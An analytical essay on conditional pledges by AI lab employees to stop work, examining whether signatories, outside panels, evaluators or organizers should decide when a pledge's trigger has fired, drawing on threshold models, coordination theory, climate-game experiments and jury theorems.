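# Who decides whether the trigger of an AI employee pledge has fired

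## What a conditional employee pledge is and why it needs a decider

A conditional employee pledge is a promise by people who work at a company to take a stated action together, such as stopping work or resigning, if stated conditions come true. In 2026, staff at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and outsiders who hoped to persuade them, discussed such pledges as a way to slow the technology down. The employees who make the pledge, called signatories, gain safety in numbers, because a company can replace or punish one researcher who walks out much more easily than several hundred who leave on the same day. A signatory who keeps working after the conditions come true has broken her word to her colleagues, whether or not a court would enforce the pledge.

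A pledge can have either or both of two kinds of condition. The first is that enough people have signed, which can be checked by counting. The second is that a company has crossed a line the signatories agreed on beforehand. This event is the trigger, and somebody has to rule on whether it has happened. The person or body that does so is the decider. Two proposals that appeared on web forums in 2026 show the difference fairly clearly, because one of them has no trigger.

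### A pledge that only counts

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, was inspired by synthetic biology, where researchers agreed to halt work on "mirror life" because they could not rule out a catastrophe. Under the proposed pledge, if at least N employees from each of the world's frontier AI labs sign, every signatory will walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months. The proposal leaves N and K open and provisionally lists seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Walking away means doing anything other than capability work, so a signatory could take a vacation, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to the office but work only on safety projects.

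A secure website would collect real names, check that each signatory works at one of the labs, and keep the names secret unless the count is reached. Meanwhile it would publish a running tally for each lab, with the labs' own names disguised. The proposal gives the made-up figures of 27 signatories at Org. A, 98 at Org. B and 125 at Org. C. Since the condition applies lab by lab, the total is irrelevant and only the smallest tally matters. With n₁ to n₇ for the number of signatories at each of the seven labs, the pledge takes effect when

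min(n₁, n₂, …, n₇) ≥ N.

If the three labs in the illustration were the only ones and N were 50, 250 people would have signed, but the pledge would still bind nobody because Org. A would be 23 short. Anyone who can see the tallies can work this out without interpreting anything.

Somebody still has to decide which companies belong on the list, confirm that signatories work where they claim to, and remove those who leave their lab or change their minds. By the proposal's own account, there is no real solution for checking employment, because any way of authenticating a work email address risks alerting the employer. These tasks are clerical and fall to the organizer, the person or group that drafts the pledge, verifies the signatures and holds the list of names.

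The weakness of a count-only pledge is that the stoppage begins when the slowest lab gets its Nth signature, and that day may have no connection with anything the labs are doing. This may be good enough for the proposal's own purpose, which is to slow the race for a while and make governments pay attention. It is less useful to a researcher who finds her company's present conduct tolerable and would stop work only over some particular danger. The proposal ends with questions for readers that partly cover her case, including whether the condition should take a different form and what future evidence would make them much more likely to pledge. Any good answer to the question about evidence would also be a draft of a trigger.

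### A pledge with a line in it

A forum post from later in 2026 on whether AI safety staff need a union opens with such a researcher. She joins a company because of its safety promises, writes down the point at which she would quit, and tells her manager. A few months later the company drops the promises. If she alone threatens to leave, she is unlikely to change anyone's mind, and if she stays, her next threat will carry less weight.

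The post argues that a conventional union is a poor fit. American labor law gives unions a say over wages, hours and conditions of employment, but little say over business strategy. It also excludes supervisors, which the post takes to cover most people who lead a research team. A commenter disputes this, saying the legal test depends on powers such as hiring and firing. The post proposes a simpler arrangement in which employees agree on a set of red lines, all sign the same text, and all resign if the company crosses one.

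Wording the lines is the hard part, as the post itself says. People with work visas to protect, or with millions of dollars in shares that they would forfeit by leaving, will not resign over one alarming test result, and their employer knows it. If the line is drawn at outright disaster, a mass resignation will come too late to do any good. A company that does not care about safety would also look for loopholes in the text and go right up to the line. I doubt any wording could prevent this when the trigger is an event, though it can't happen when the trigger is a count.

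The post's only suggestion for who would decide whether the company has crossed a line is a third party, which could also hold the signatures in confidence and report only their number to the employer. The post adds that this may only move the problem to someone else. That concern seems valid, since the third party would have to find out what happened inside a company where it does not work, and then get several hundred nervous employees to accept its answer. Still, people often take hard questions to referees and arbitrators, and some choices of referee work far better than others.

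The two proposals also differ in how much a mistake would harm signatories. After a few months away from capability work, a signatory may still have a job to return to. Resignation is final, and one reader of the union post objected that it also ends any bargaining power the employee had. Signatories will want more certainty from the decider before they take a more drastic action.

### Where organizing stands in late 2026

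Staff at AI companies organized a great deal in 2026, mostly in forms other than a pledge. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's British employees voted in May to unionize, in an effort to stop the company from providing AI for military use. At Meta, over 1,600 workers signed a petition against the collection of their computer-use data to train AI models. In July, staff from several competing labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed it (Fortune, 2026). Asking a government to prepare for a slowdown is a much smaller commitment than promising to stop work oneself, which may partly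 explain why executives could sign.

Concern grew in September, when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned over the dangers of the technology. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed it in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause. Two people told the reporters that colleagues joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed. That same week, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers jointly hold a company to its safety commitments. This aim is close to the purpose of an event trigger, but it doesn't require anyone to stop work.

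In October there were signs at OpenAI that staff pressure can work and that it can put jobs at risk. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe how staff prevailed over one of the company's most senior people. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that month. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that the three came away from simultaneous meetings with three different reasons, and that the company later spoke of a larger breach of trust without specifying it.

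By November organizers were publicly calling on AI staff to form their own associations, and the coalition was already supporting those who were interested. The organizers recommended skipping formal union recognition. They argued that American law already gives some protection to two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, and that top researchers are so hard to replace that a company would rather negotiate than lose a dozen of them. One of their examples comes close to a conditional pledge. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a kind of model that is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. The researchers could ask organized colleagues at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. A yes would be a promise to act if a specific event occurred, but the organizers did not say who would decide whether a new Anthropic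 model was of the forbidden kind.

No pledge with an event trigger had become public at any AI company by then. One could exist privately, since both forum proposals would keep the names secret. But anyone choosing a decider today has no working AI pledge to copy, and must reason from the proposals and from how people settle similar questions elsewhere.

### What the decider has to do

Suppose that 400 employees at three AI labs have pledged to stop capability work for three months if a model at any of the labs reaches that lab's own highest danger threshold and the lab keeps using it without the safeguards it promised for that level. A danger threshold is a level of AI capability or risk at which a company has said it will add safeguards or halt. The pledge already has the number of signatories it requires, so whether they must stop work depends only on whether its condition, the trigger,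 has been met. Then a rumor spreads that a new model at one of the labs, Lab A, has reached the highest threshold in testing and that engineers there are still using it to write code.

The decider now has three jobs, and they call for rather different abilities.

1. Establish the facts. Somebody has to find out what the tests measured, who is using the model and for what, and which safeguards are actually running. Nearly all of the evidence sits inside Lab A. Signatories at the other two labs may know no more than a newspaper reader does, and most of those at Lab A will not have seen the test results either.

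2. Apply the pledge's words to the facts. This can be hard even when nobody disputes what happened. Has a model "reached" a threshold if the lab's own report concludes only that it might have? Does "using" include a dozen engineers trying the model out, or does it start with paying customers? If the lab promised four safeguards and has three in place, is it "without" them? And if it rewrote its thresholds last week, which version counts?

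3. Announce the result. The verdict is either "fired" or "not fired", and it has to reach 400 people at three companies at about the same time, in a form that they can recognize as genuine. It needs reasons too, enough to convince people who are about to risk their jobs, without giving away secrets that would expose whoever supplied the evidence.

Professional drafters also struggle with ambiguous wording. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill, which Anthropic had been circulating privately, that would let the US government halt a model's training only after proving in court that the model poses an imminent risk. He points out that a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year might or might not count as "present or impending", the bill's phrase. A pledge that researchers write in their spare time will leave more such questions open.

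Different bodies can do the three jobs. An organization that is very good at testing models may not want to tell 400 people to stop work, and a person whom all 400 trust may be unable to understand a test report. It helps to ask which of the jobs each candidate could do, and who would do the rest.

### Four candidates and five tests

The signatories could vote on whether the trigger has fired. They could name a panel in the text of the pledge, made up of outsiders they trust who work for none of the labs. They could rely on an organization that already examines AI models. This could be an external evaluator, which tests a company's models or reviews its safety claims from outside, or a safety institute, a government body that tests models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. These count as one candidate here because both have testing skills the signatories could use, and neither exists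 to serve a pledge. Or the signatories could leave the decision to the organizer, who has the list of names and can reach everyone on it.

Five tests separate these candidates.

- Capture is influence over the decider by someone with a stake in the verdict, whether through money, access, employment, pressure or friendship.
- Speed is the time from the first credible report to a verdict, set against how long a stoppage would still make a difference.
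- Competence is the ability to understand the technical evidence and to read the pledge's wording correctly.
- Confidentiality is the ability to receive secret evidence, and to know who the signatories are, without leaking either.
- The risk of a split verdict is the chance that the decider's members, or the signatories who receive the ruling, divide openly over it, so that some stop work and others stay, and those who stopped lose their safety in numbers.

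In the example, Lab A is the obvious source of capture, but not the only one. The signatories stand to lose three months' pay or more if the verdict is "fired", and an organizer who has spent a year collecting signatures may badly want to see them used. Doing better on one test can also mean doing worse on another. Lab A employs or gives system access to most of the people best able to judge its test results, so choosing a more competent decider tends to raise the risk of capture. Taking more time to check evidence makes an error less likely but leaves the model in use for longer.

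The right weight for each test depends on which error the signatories fear more. If the decider wrongly rules that the trigger has not fired, Lab A goes on using a dangerous model and can cite the verdict in its defense. A wrong ruling that it has fired makes 400 people stop work for no reason, and some of them may lose their jobs. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* points out that a signatory who lost their job while on an H-1B visa, the usual American permit for skilled foreign workers, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Probably few of the 400 would sign a pledge again.

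## Why signatories need one verdict they all accept

A pledge could do without a decider. Its text would describe the trigger, and each of the 400 signatories in the example would follow the news, ask around, and stop work if she concluded that the trigger had fired. This has some appeal, because there would be no decider for Lab A to capture and no outsider would have to see the lab's secrets.

But 400 people who judge alone, from unequal evidence and a text open to more than one reading, will not all reach the same conclusion. Suppose the trigger has fired and each signatory has a 70% chance of recognizing this. Then about 280 will conclude that they must stop work, and 120 that they need not. That is fairly good accuracy for such an unclear question, but it may still be too low for any stoppage to happen, because each of the 280 also cares how many colleagues will stop with her.

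### From 280 willing to none

Each signatory has a participation threshold, the number of colleagues who must act before she will act too. Someone with savings and a standing job offer may need only 100, whereas someone on a work visa may want 300. Suppose the thresholds in the example are spread evenly from 100 to 300, and the 280 who believe the trigger has fired are representative of the group. Before anyone stops work, all 280 tell the organizer they are willing to stop, and the organizer posts the total.

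Nine in ten of the 280 have a threshold of 280 or lower, so 252 stay willing to stop work and 28 withdraw. Some of the 252 have thresholds above 252, so the count falls to about 213, then to 158, then to 81. Nobody will act with fewer than 100 colleagues, so the next count is zero. All 280 keep working even though they still believe that the pledge obliges them to stop.

Write A for the number of signatories who accept that the trigger has fired, and nₜ for the number still willing after t rounds. Then

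nₜ₊₁ = A × (nₜ − 100) / 200,

where the fraction (nₜ − 100) / 200 counts as 0 if it is negative and as 1 if it is above 1. The first count, n₀, is A itself.

If 320 people accept that the trigger has fired, the first count exceeds the highest threshold, so nobody withdraws and all 320 stop work. The count holds steady only if the fraction starts at 1, so A must be at least 300, or 75% of the signatories. At 299 the count shrinks by only a person or two at first, but it reaches zero after twelve rounds. If the 400 judged independently, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that 300 or more would be right is less than 2%. In practice they would talk to each other and read the same articles, so the number who are right could be well above or below the expected 280, which makes it even harder for any of them to guess.

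A signatory accepts a verdict when she treats it as settling whether she is obliged to act, and she can do that even if she would have ruled differently herself. With a decider, the signatories therefore need to agree about the decider rather than about Lab A's test report, and they can do so before they sign, when nobody knows which way the ruling will go.

By the same calculation, Lab A could defeat a "fired" verdict without capturing the decider, by getting 101 of the 400 signatories to doubt the ruling. An old consulting contract or a careless sentence in the decider's reasons might be enough. A "not fired" verdict is much harder to defeat. If 250 signatories rejected one and wanted to stop anyway, their count would fall from 250 to about 188, 109, 12 and zero. A mistaken "fired" verdict can therefore fail for lack of support, but a mistaken "not fired" verdict stands unless 300 signatories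 reject it and can find each other.

### What the figure of 300 depends on

The arithmetic adapts a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, considered people who must choose between two actions when the costs and benefits depend on how many others choose each. His main illustration is a riot, but he lists strikes as well, and expects teachers without tenure to want more company than teachers with it. If F(x) is the share of a group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, then

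r(t + 1) = F[r(t)].

The pledge example multiplies the right-hand side of the equation by the share of signatories who accept the verdict. It also starts with a large number and shrinks, whereas Granovetter's riots mostly grow from a single instigator, though he does mention the "reverse bandwagon".

Granovetter's best-known example has 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins him, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the crowd is almost identical, but the riot stops at one person. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at roughly 12.2.

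He concluded that one shouldn't infer what people wanted from what the group did. If a stoppage at the AI labs collapsed, reporters would probably write that the staff had never been serious, when the same staff with slightly different thresholds might have walked out together. So for someone choosing a decider, the 75% figure is only an illustration. A different spread of thresholds would give a different figure, even if there were still 400 signatories and those who accept the verdict were still representative of them.

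| Participation thresholds | Acceptances needed for all accepters to act | Outcome if 280 accept |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 100 to 300 | 300 (75%) | Nobody acts |
| Evenly from 50 to 250 | 250 (about 63%) | All 280 act |
| Exactly 200 for everyone | 200 (50%) | All 280 act |
| 100 people would act alone, the other 300 run evenly from 100 to 300 | 300 (75%) | 70 act |

The last row may show the worst outcome. A core of unusually committed signatories does not change how many acceptances the group needs. If too few signatories accept the verdict, 70 people stop work without the protection the pledge was supposed to give them.

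A few other assumptions matter as much as the spread. One is that whether signatories accept the verdict is unrelated to how cautious they are. Signatories with the most to lose have a motive to find a "fired" verdict unconvincing. If the 120 who rejected it were those with the highest thresholds, the highest remaining threshold would be 240 and all 280 others would act. In that case, the break-even falls to 200. If the 120 with the lowest thresholds rejected the verdict instead, the number willing to act would fall from 280 to 240, then to 160, and then to zero.

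Another assumption is that every colleague counts equally. Granovetter tried giving friends twice the weight of strangers. Someone with a threshold of 50% would normally hold back if 48 people in a crowd of 100 had joined. But if she knows 20 of them and 15 of those have joined, her weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and she joins. The same weighting can break up a stoppage. Suppose a signatory needs 300 of the 400, or 75%, to be willing, and the organizer's total shows that 320 are. She works at Lab A with 60 signatories she knows well, only 15 of whom are willing. Her weighted count is 335 out of 460, about 73%, so she withdraws. Doubts about a verdict are likely to cluster at the accused lab, so signatories there may withdraw even when 80% of all signatories accept it.

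In the example, people can also change their minds without losing anything, because the organizer takes the count before anyone stops. If people pledge to resign and nobody counts beforehand, those who leave first cannot take back their resignations if the others don't follow.

### Everyone must know that the others accept it

So far the signatories could see an honest total. Suppose instead that each has to guess how many will act, and that all 400 privately accept a "fired" verdict. The outcome then depends on what they expect of each other, even with the same verdict and the same thresholds. If each expects 190 people to act, she can work out that only 180 will find 190 enough, that only 160 will find 180 enough, and so on down to zero. If each expects 210, the same reasoning leads to 220, 240, 280, 360 and finally all 400.

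To find the dividing point, set nₜ₊₁ equal to nₜ in the formula, which gives

n* = 100 × A / (A − 200).

If all 400 signatories accept the verdict, n* is 200. If 320 accept it, n* is about 267, so those 320 need to start out expecting more than 267 of them to act. If only 300 accept it, n* is 300, which leaves no room for doubt that all of them will act.

People who want to act together therefore need common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Dragu and Polborn (2013) apply the idea to officials whose government orders them to violate human rights. They argue that if the relevant law is common knowledge, it can shape what each official expects the others to do when the order comes, so publicizing the law can restrain the government. AI staff are in much the same position as these officials, because both work for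 leaders who want something done, and anyone who refuses alone is in trouble.

The decider should post its verdict on a public page at an hour fixed in advance, so that every signatory knows the others can see it too. The page doesn't need to name any signatories. If the decider sends private messages instead, each signatory knows the verdict but can't tell whether the others have read theirs, or whether they believe anyone else has. Several respected opinions are no substitute for one verdict. If an evaluator, a famous professor and the organizer publish different opinions, signatories again have to judge alone, guessing which opinion their colleagues will follow.

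### Why people follow rulings that nobody enforces

No decider can force 400 people to leave their desks. Political scientists and lawyers have long thought about similar situations, because constitutions and treaties often have no enforcer above the parties.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defense of citizens' rights against their own government as a coordination problem. Officials respect a limit out of self-interest if citizens will react together when somebody oversteps it. To react together, citizens need a shared idea of what counts as overstepping. Weingast argues that they find it hard to settle on one without help because their situations differ. Signatories at three competing labs, some rich and some on visas, have the same difficulty.

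*What is Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) offers one answer, using a model with one seller and two buyers. The seller deals with both buyers repeatedly and can sometimes cut costs at one buyer's expense. If both buyers would respond with a one-period boycott, that would deter the seller from cheating. But a boycott costs the buyers money too, and each has its own view of what counts as cheating, which the other can't see. When one complains, the other can't tell whether the complaint is sound, and the seller can't predict what will set off a boycott.

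Hadfield and Weingast then add an institution that publicly classifies the seller's conduct as wrongful or not wrongful but has no power to punish anyone. Both buyers can now boycott whenever the institution rules against the seller, and a seller who expects this will avoid conduct that would be ruled wrongful. The arrangement holds if the rulings match each buyer's private view often enough to make the occasional boycott worthwhile, and if each buyer thinks it likely enough that the other also finds the rulings good enough. A buyer who stands to lose more from cheating will tolerate a rougher match. Signatories who fear a catastrophe may similarly accept a decider whose judgment they think is only fairly good.

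The model also implies what sort of institution can play this role. It needs the last word, because any set of rules leaves gaps and two rival interpreters would restore the original confusion. Its reasoning should be public and consistent enough for the buyers to predict. It should also have no interest in the outcome, because a biased institution is harder to predict, which leaves people less sure what everyone else will do. This reason for neutrality, which Hadfield and Weingast give, differs from the one lawyers generally give, which is fairness.

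They point out another problem with vagueness. When the ruling is clear, a buyer who fails to boycott shows that she no longer supports the arrangement. When it is unclear, the other buyer can't tell whether she has stopped supporting it or made an honest mistake. Similarly, a signatory who keeps working after a clear verdict that the trigger has fired has visibly broken her word. Without a verdict, she can say, perhaps truthfully, that she read the pledge differently.

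The model fits a pledge to stop work temporarily better than a pledge to resign. Its buyers go through with a boycott that hurts them today because backing out would end the seller's fear of boycotts for good. People who stop work for three months have a similar reason to follow through, since they could stop work again next year. After 400 people resign, they can't threaten to resign again, so this reason to follow a verdict they dislike mostly disappears. In the model, a boycott also needs both buyers, while one of 400 signatories can tell herself that her absence won't matter.

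Real tribunals provide some evidence. Ginsburg and McAdams (2004) asked in *Adjudicating in anarchy* why governments obey international courts that cannot punish them. In 1872 an arbitration panel ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage done by the *Alabama*, a ship built in Britain and sold to the Confederacy. Britain paid, though the panel could not force it to. Ginsburg and McAdams argue that in many such disputes each side wants to win but would rather yield than fight, so both gain from any rule about who should yield. But two countries that agree the first to possess a territory keeps it might still fight because they disagree about what possession means or who arrived first.

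A ruling can help with both kinds of disagreement. If the rule is ambiguous, the court's answer gives the parties a focal point, an outcome that each expects the other to settle on. If the facts are in doubt, the parties learn about them from the ruling and change their beliefs. These correspond to two of the decider's jobs, applying the pledge's words and establishing what happened at Lab A. To supply a focal point, a decider mainly has to be conspicuous and have no rival. It needn't know more than the signatories about what "using" a model means. To change their beliefs about the facts, it must have seen better evidence than they have, and they must think it would report that evidence honestly. Signatories might not trust a decider close to Lab A to do that, and a well-liked outsider with no access might not have seen the evidence.

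The record of international courts should be read with caution. Paulson (2004) notes that commentators consider defiance of the International Court of Justice's final judgments very rare, but also that compliance is often hard to determine, since official declarations may not match conduct and a judgment's effects can take years to appear. Governments must also consent to the court's jurisdiction, so the disputes they could not bear to lose often never reach it. Signatories consent in advance too, which helps the comparison. The comparison is weaker on the risks of ignoring a ruling. Two governments quarreling over territory both risk a war if they ignore it, while a signatory who ignores a verdict that the trigger has fired just goes to work as usual, at no risk to her job. A focal point has less influence when one choice is safe whatever the others do, which is why the cascade runs towards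 everyone staying.

### Experiments with a danger point nobody can locate

Laboratory experiments have measured how uncertainty about a threshold affects promises. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to buy poker chips for a common pot, with ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid each member €0.05, but if the pot fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, and everyone saw the pledges. They then chose how many chips to contribute and were free to break their pledges.

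Some groups knew that the danger point was 150 chips, so 15 chips from each player would prevent the loss. Others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. A computerized spinning wheel would pick the value after they had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the players knew the exact size of the loss, which made no significant difference.

Of the 20 groups that knew the danger point, 18 avoided the loss, and in each of the other two a single player gave far less than they had pledged. All 20 groups that did not know it suffered the loss, and sixteen of them gave so little that they would have lost whatever the wheel showed. Players who did not know the danger point pledged slightly more on average than those who did, at nearly 16 chips each, but their typical group's pot held fewer than 80 chips. About four in five of them gave less than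 they had pledged, compared with one in fifty when the danger point was known.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a follow-up experiment on how much uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation fail. It used the same game with five ranges centered on 150 chips, and Barrett and Dannenberg calculated beforehand where cooperation should fail. Suppose the group is giving just enough to be safe. A player who then holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and forgoes €0.05, for a gain of €0.95. If the range is R chips wide, she also raises the chance of the €15 loss by 1/R. Giving the chip is worth it only if 15/R is at least 0.95, so R can be no more than about 15.8. Cooperation should therefore succeed with a range of 10 chips and fail with a range of 20.

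| Possible danger points (chips) | Groups out of 10 certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145-to-155 version still gave themselves at least a 30% chance of escape. No group escaped when the range was 20 chips or wider. These results fit the prediction well. However, the results for the narrowest and widest ranges match the 2012 paper so closely that the second study probably reuses that paper's sessions for those ranges. If so, the two papers together cover about 700 students, not 900.

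In the middle rows, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the doubt, but every group still failed. A decider that reports the trigger has "probably" fired, or that three of its four elements are present, may likewise remove much of the doubt and still leave enough for people to stay put. This supports asking the decider for a plain "fired" or "not fired", whatever majority its members need to reach that verdict. A trigger that is hard to judge may still be better than none, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate more with an uncertain danger point than with no danger point.

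This evidence doesn't show that a ruling would solve the problem, because the experiments had no referee. The closest thing to one was the experimenter, who told some groups the exact danger point. Participants had no reason to doubt that information, but whoever rules on an AI pledge's trigger will have critics, and Lab A may be among the most vocal.

The students' incentives were also very different from those of AI staff. A fair share of 15 chips cost €6 and protected €15, so each player gained by cooperating as long as the others did their part. A signatory gives up three months' pay, and perhaps her career, for a benefit she shares with everyone else in the world. That should make her promise harder to keep than a student's. But the students saw each other only as letters on a screen and had no reputation to protect, while AI researchers in neighboring teams may work together for years.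 It is hard to say which difference matters more. The finding that cooperation fails suddenly at a certain level of doubt seems more likely to apply to AI staff than any of the percentages, because Barrett and Dannenberg predicted it from the incentives. Nobody knows where that level lies for 400 employees, though.

The players also knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that earlier experiments of this kind treated uncertainty as a known probability distribution, as with a wheel whose range everyone can see. Signatories who hear a rumor about Lab A have no agreed odds and might disagree about how uncertain they should be.

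## Letting the signatories vote

The simplest way to get one verdict is for the organizer to put the question to all 400 signatories and accept the answer that gets more votes. The organizer then doesn't have to find an outsider whom employees at all three labs trust, and Lab A can't control the verdict by befriending two or three people. Unions regularly hold votes like this, so the organizer could mostly copy their procedures.

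### How a vote would run

Britain first allowed online strike ballots in August 2026, and the Department for Business and Trade's *Code of Practice on Electronic and Workplace Balloting* (2026) explains how to run one. The code covers only ballots that British law regulates, so it wouldn't bind a vote held under a private pledge, but most of its precautions would suit one.

Under the code, a union can't count its own ballot. It gives a list of eligible members to a scrutineer, an independent body with legal and security qualifications, which runs the vote. Each voter gets a random identifier and a single-use login code. One database matches identifiers to names and another matches identifiers to votes, so someone who broke into only the second would see the votes but not who cast them. The scrutineer can still connect the two, for example to help a voter with technical trouble, so secrecy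 depends on the scrutineer's honesty as well as on the software.

The scrutineer must send the voting codes to personal email addresses or phones, never to accounts the employer controls. After a member votes, a message on her screen confirms that her vote arrived but doesn't show how she voted. She gets no email about it, so nobody can make her prove her choice. The code also suggests avoiding cloud servers that belong to the employer in the dispute, which would rule out Google's for a pledge with signatories at Google DeepMind. The requirement to record the internet address behind each vote fits a pledge badly, because although it helps in investigating fraud, it could also reveal that somebody voted from a desk at Lab A.

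The pledge would have to say who may call a vote. If only the organizer can, she can prevent a "fired" verdict by never calling one. If any signatory can, all 400 may have to vote on every rumor. A reasonable compromise is to let any 20 signatories require the scrutineer to hold a vote, and to forbid a second vote on the same event unless new evidence has come out.

The ballot should ask only whether the trigger has fired, because signatories have already promised what they will do if it does. British strike ballots instead ask members whether they are prepared to take part in strike action, as *Ballot results December 2026* (2026) from the civil servants' union PCS shows. A signatory who thinks the trigger has fired, but would rather not stop work this month, should still vote "fired". Even with this wording, some people will vote on whether they are willing to stop work.

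Voters would need to see the pledge's text, a summary of the evidence and Lab A's reply. Anything sent to 400 people is likely to leak, so the most sensitive documents would have to be withheld.

British law doesn't let a union extend a ballot once it has opened. A pledge should have the same rule, because otherwise an organizer who dislikes the early results could extend the vote in the hope of better ones. Three or four days should be long enough for people who are traveling or in other time zones to vote. Gathering the evidence and Lab A's reply would probably take longer than the voting, but a verdict within two weeks seems feasible.

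### How often a majority is right

The case for trusting a majority on a question of fact goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, each have a probability p of being right, and none of them influences another. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every whole number k from just above n/2 up to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, P climbs towards 1 as the group grows.

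If 400 voters are each right 55% of the time and a coin toss settles ties, the group's decision is right about 98% of the time. A majority of five experts who are each right 80% of the time is right about 94% of the time. A large group whose members are only slightly better than chance can therefore be more accurate than a small panel of good judges. If each signatory had a 70% chance of recognizing that the trigger had fired, as in the earlier example, a majority of the 400 would almost never miss it.

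The theorem also works in reverse, so if each of the 400 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Even with good voters, the majority's accuracy depends heavily on their independence. If all 400 rely on one memo whose author is right 70% of the time, the vote is also right 70% of the time, because they have in effect let the author decide.

Partial reliance on the memo can do as much damage. Suppose 100 signatories follow the memo and the other 300 judge for themselves, each with a 55% chance of being right. When the memo is wrong, the 300 supply only about 165 of the 201 correct votes needed, so the majority is still right only 70% of the time. With just 40 followers, it is right about 82% of the time. AI staff would probably share sources much more than that. A company statement, a leaked page of test results and a respected colleague's post could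 shape most of the votes.

Many signatories would also know very little. Say 130 of the 400 work at Lab A and the other 270 work at its competitors. If the 130 are each right 70% of the time and the 270 vote at random, the majority is still right more than 99% of the time, because random votes mostly cancel out. But suppose Lab A denies everything, and 60% of the 270 vote "not fired" as a result. If the trigger has in fact fired, the majority has only about a 46% chance of being right. A signatory who has no evidence beyond the denial would do better to abstain, though a turnout requirement would push her to vote.

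### What happened when Anthropic polled its staff

Anthropic already asks employees to judge whether its models have crossed a capability threshold. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the document that reports the models' abilities and risks, included an internal survey on model use. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a similar survey among its tests of whether the model could do AI research on its own. By February 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, most of those tests had become too easy for the model, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

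METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher one.

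Anthropic messaged those five directly. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought the accurate summary was that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up, and one did not answer.

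METR also objected that sixteen people is a small sample and that an answer of "below 50%" could mean anything from no risk to nearly even odds. It criticized the survey for informing employees that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and for putting the crucial question under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Another criticism was that only people whose answers implied more risk received follow-up messages. METR had no reason to think that these messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. It agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating dangerous research.

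A pledge vote could avoid some of these faults. It would have more voters, and the scrutineer wouldn't let anyone contact the people who gave inconvenient answers. It would do less to ensure that voters are competent to judge. METR doubts that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work, and especially doubts their estimates of what a model could do at its best when they have hardly used it. Most signatories will never have used Lab A's new model. Some of the 16 Anthropic employees also had the wrong threshold in mind, even though their own company had written it. Signatories at three companies would probably make that mistake more often when reading one lab's threshold.

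### Voters with something to lose

Signatories with pay, shares or visas at stake are not neutral judges of whether the trigger has fired. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) attributes the weakness of tech unions partly to stock options. It cites official figures showing that 3.7% of American workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% in other industries. Signatories' self-interest would mostly push them towards voting "not fired", so it wouldn't cancel out as random errors from ignorance do. A secret ballot protects a signatory from her employer, but it also lets her vote "not fired" to keep her shares without any colleague knowing.

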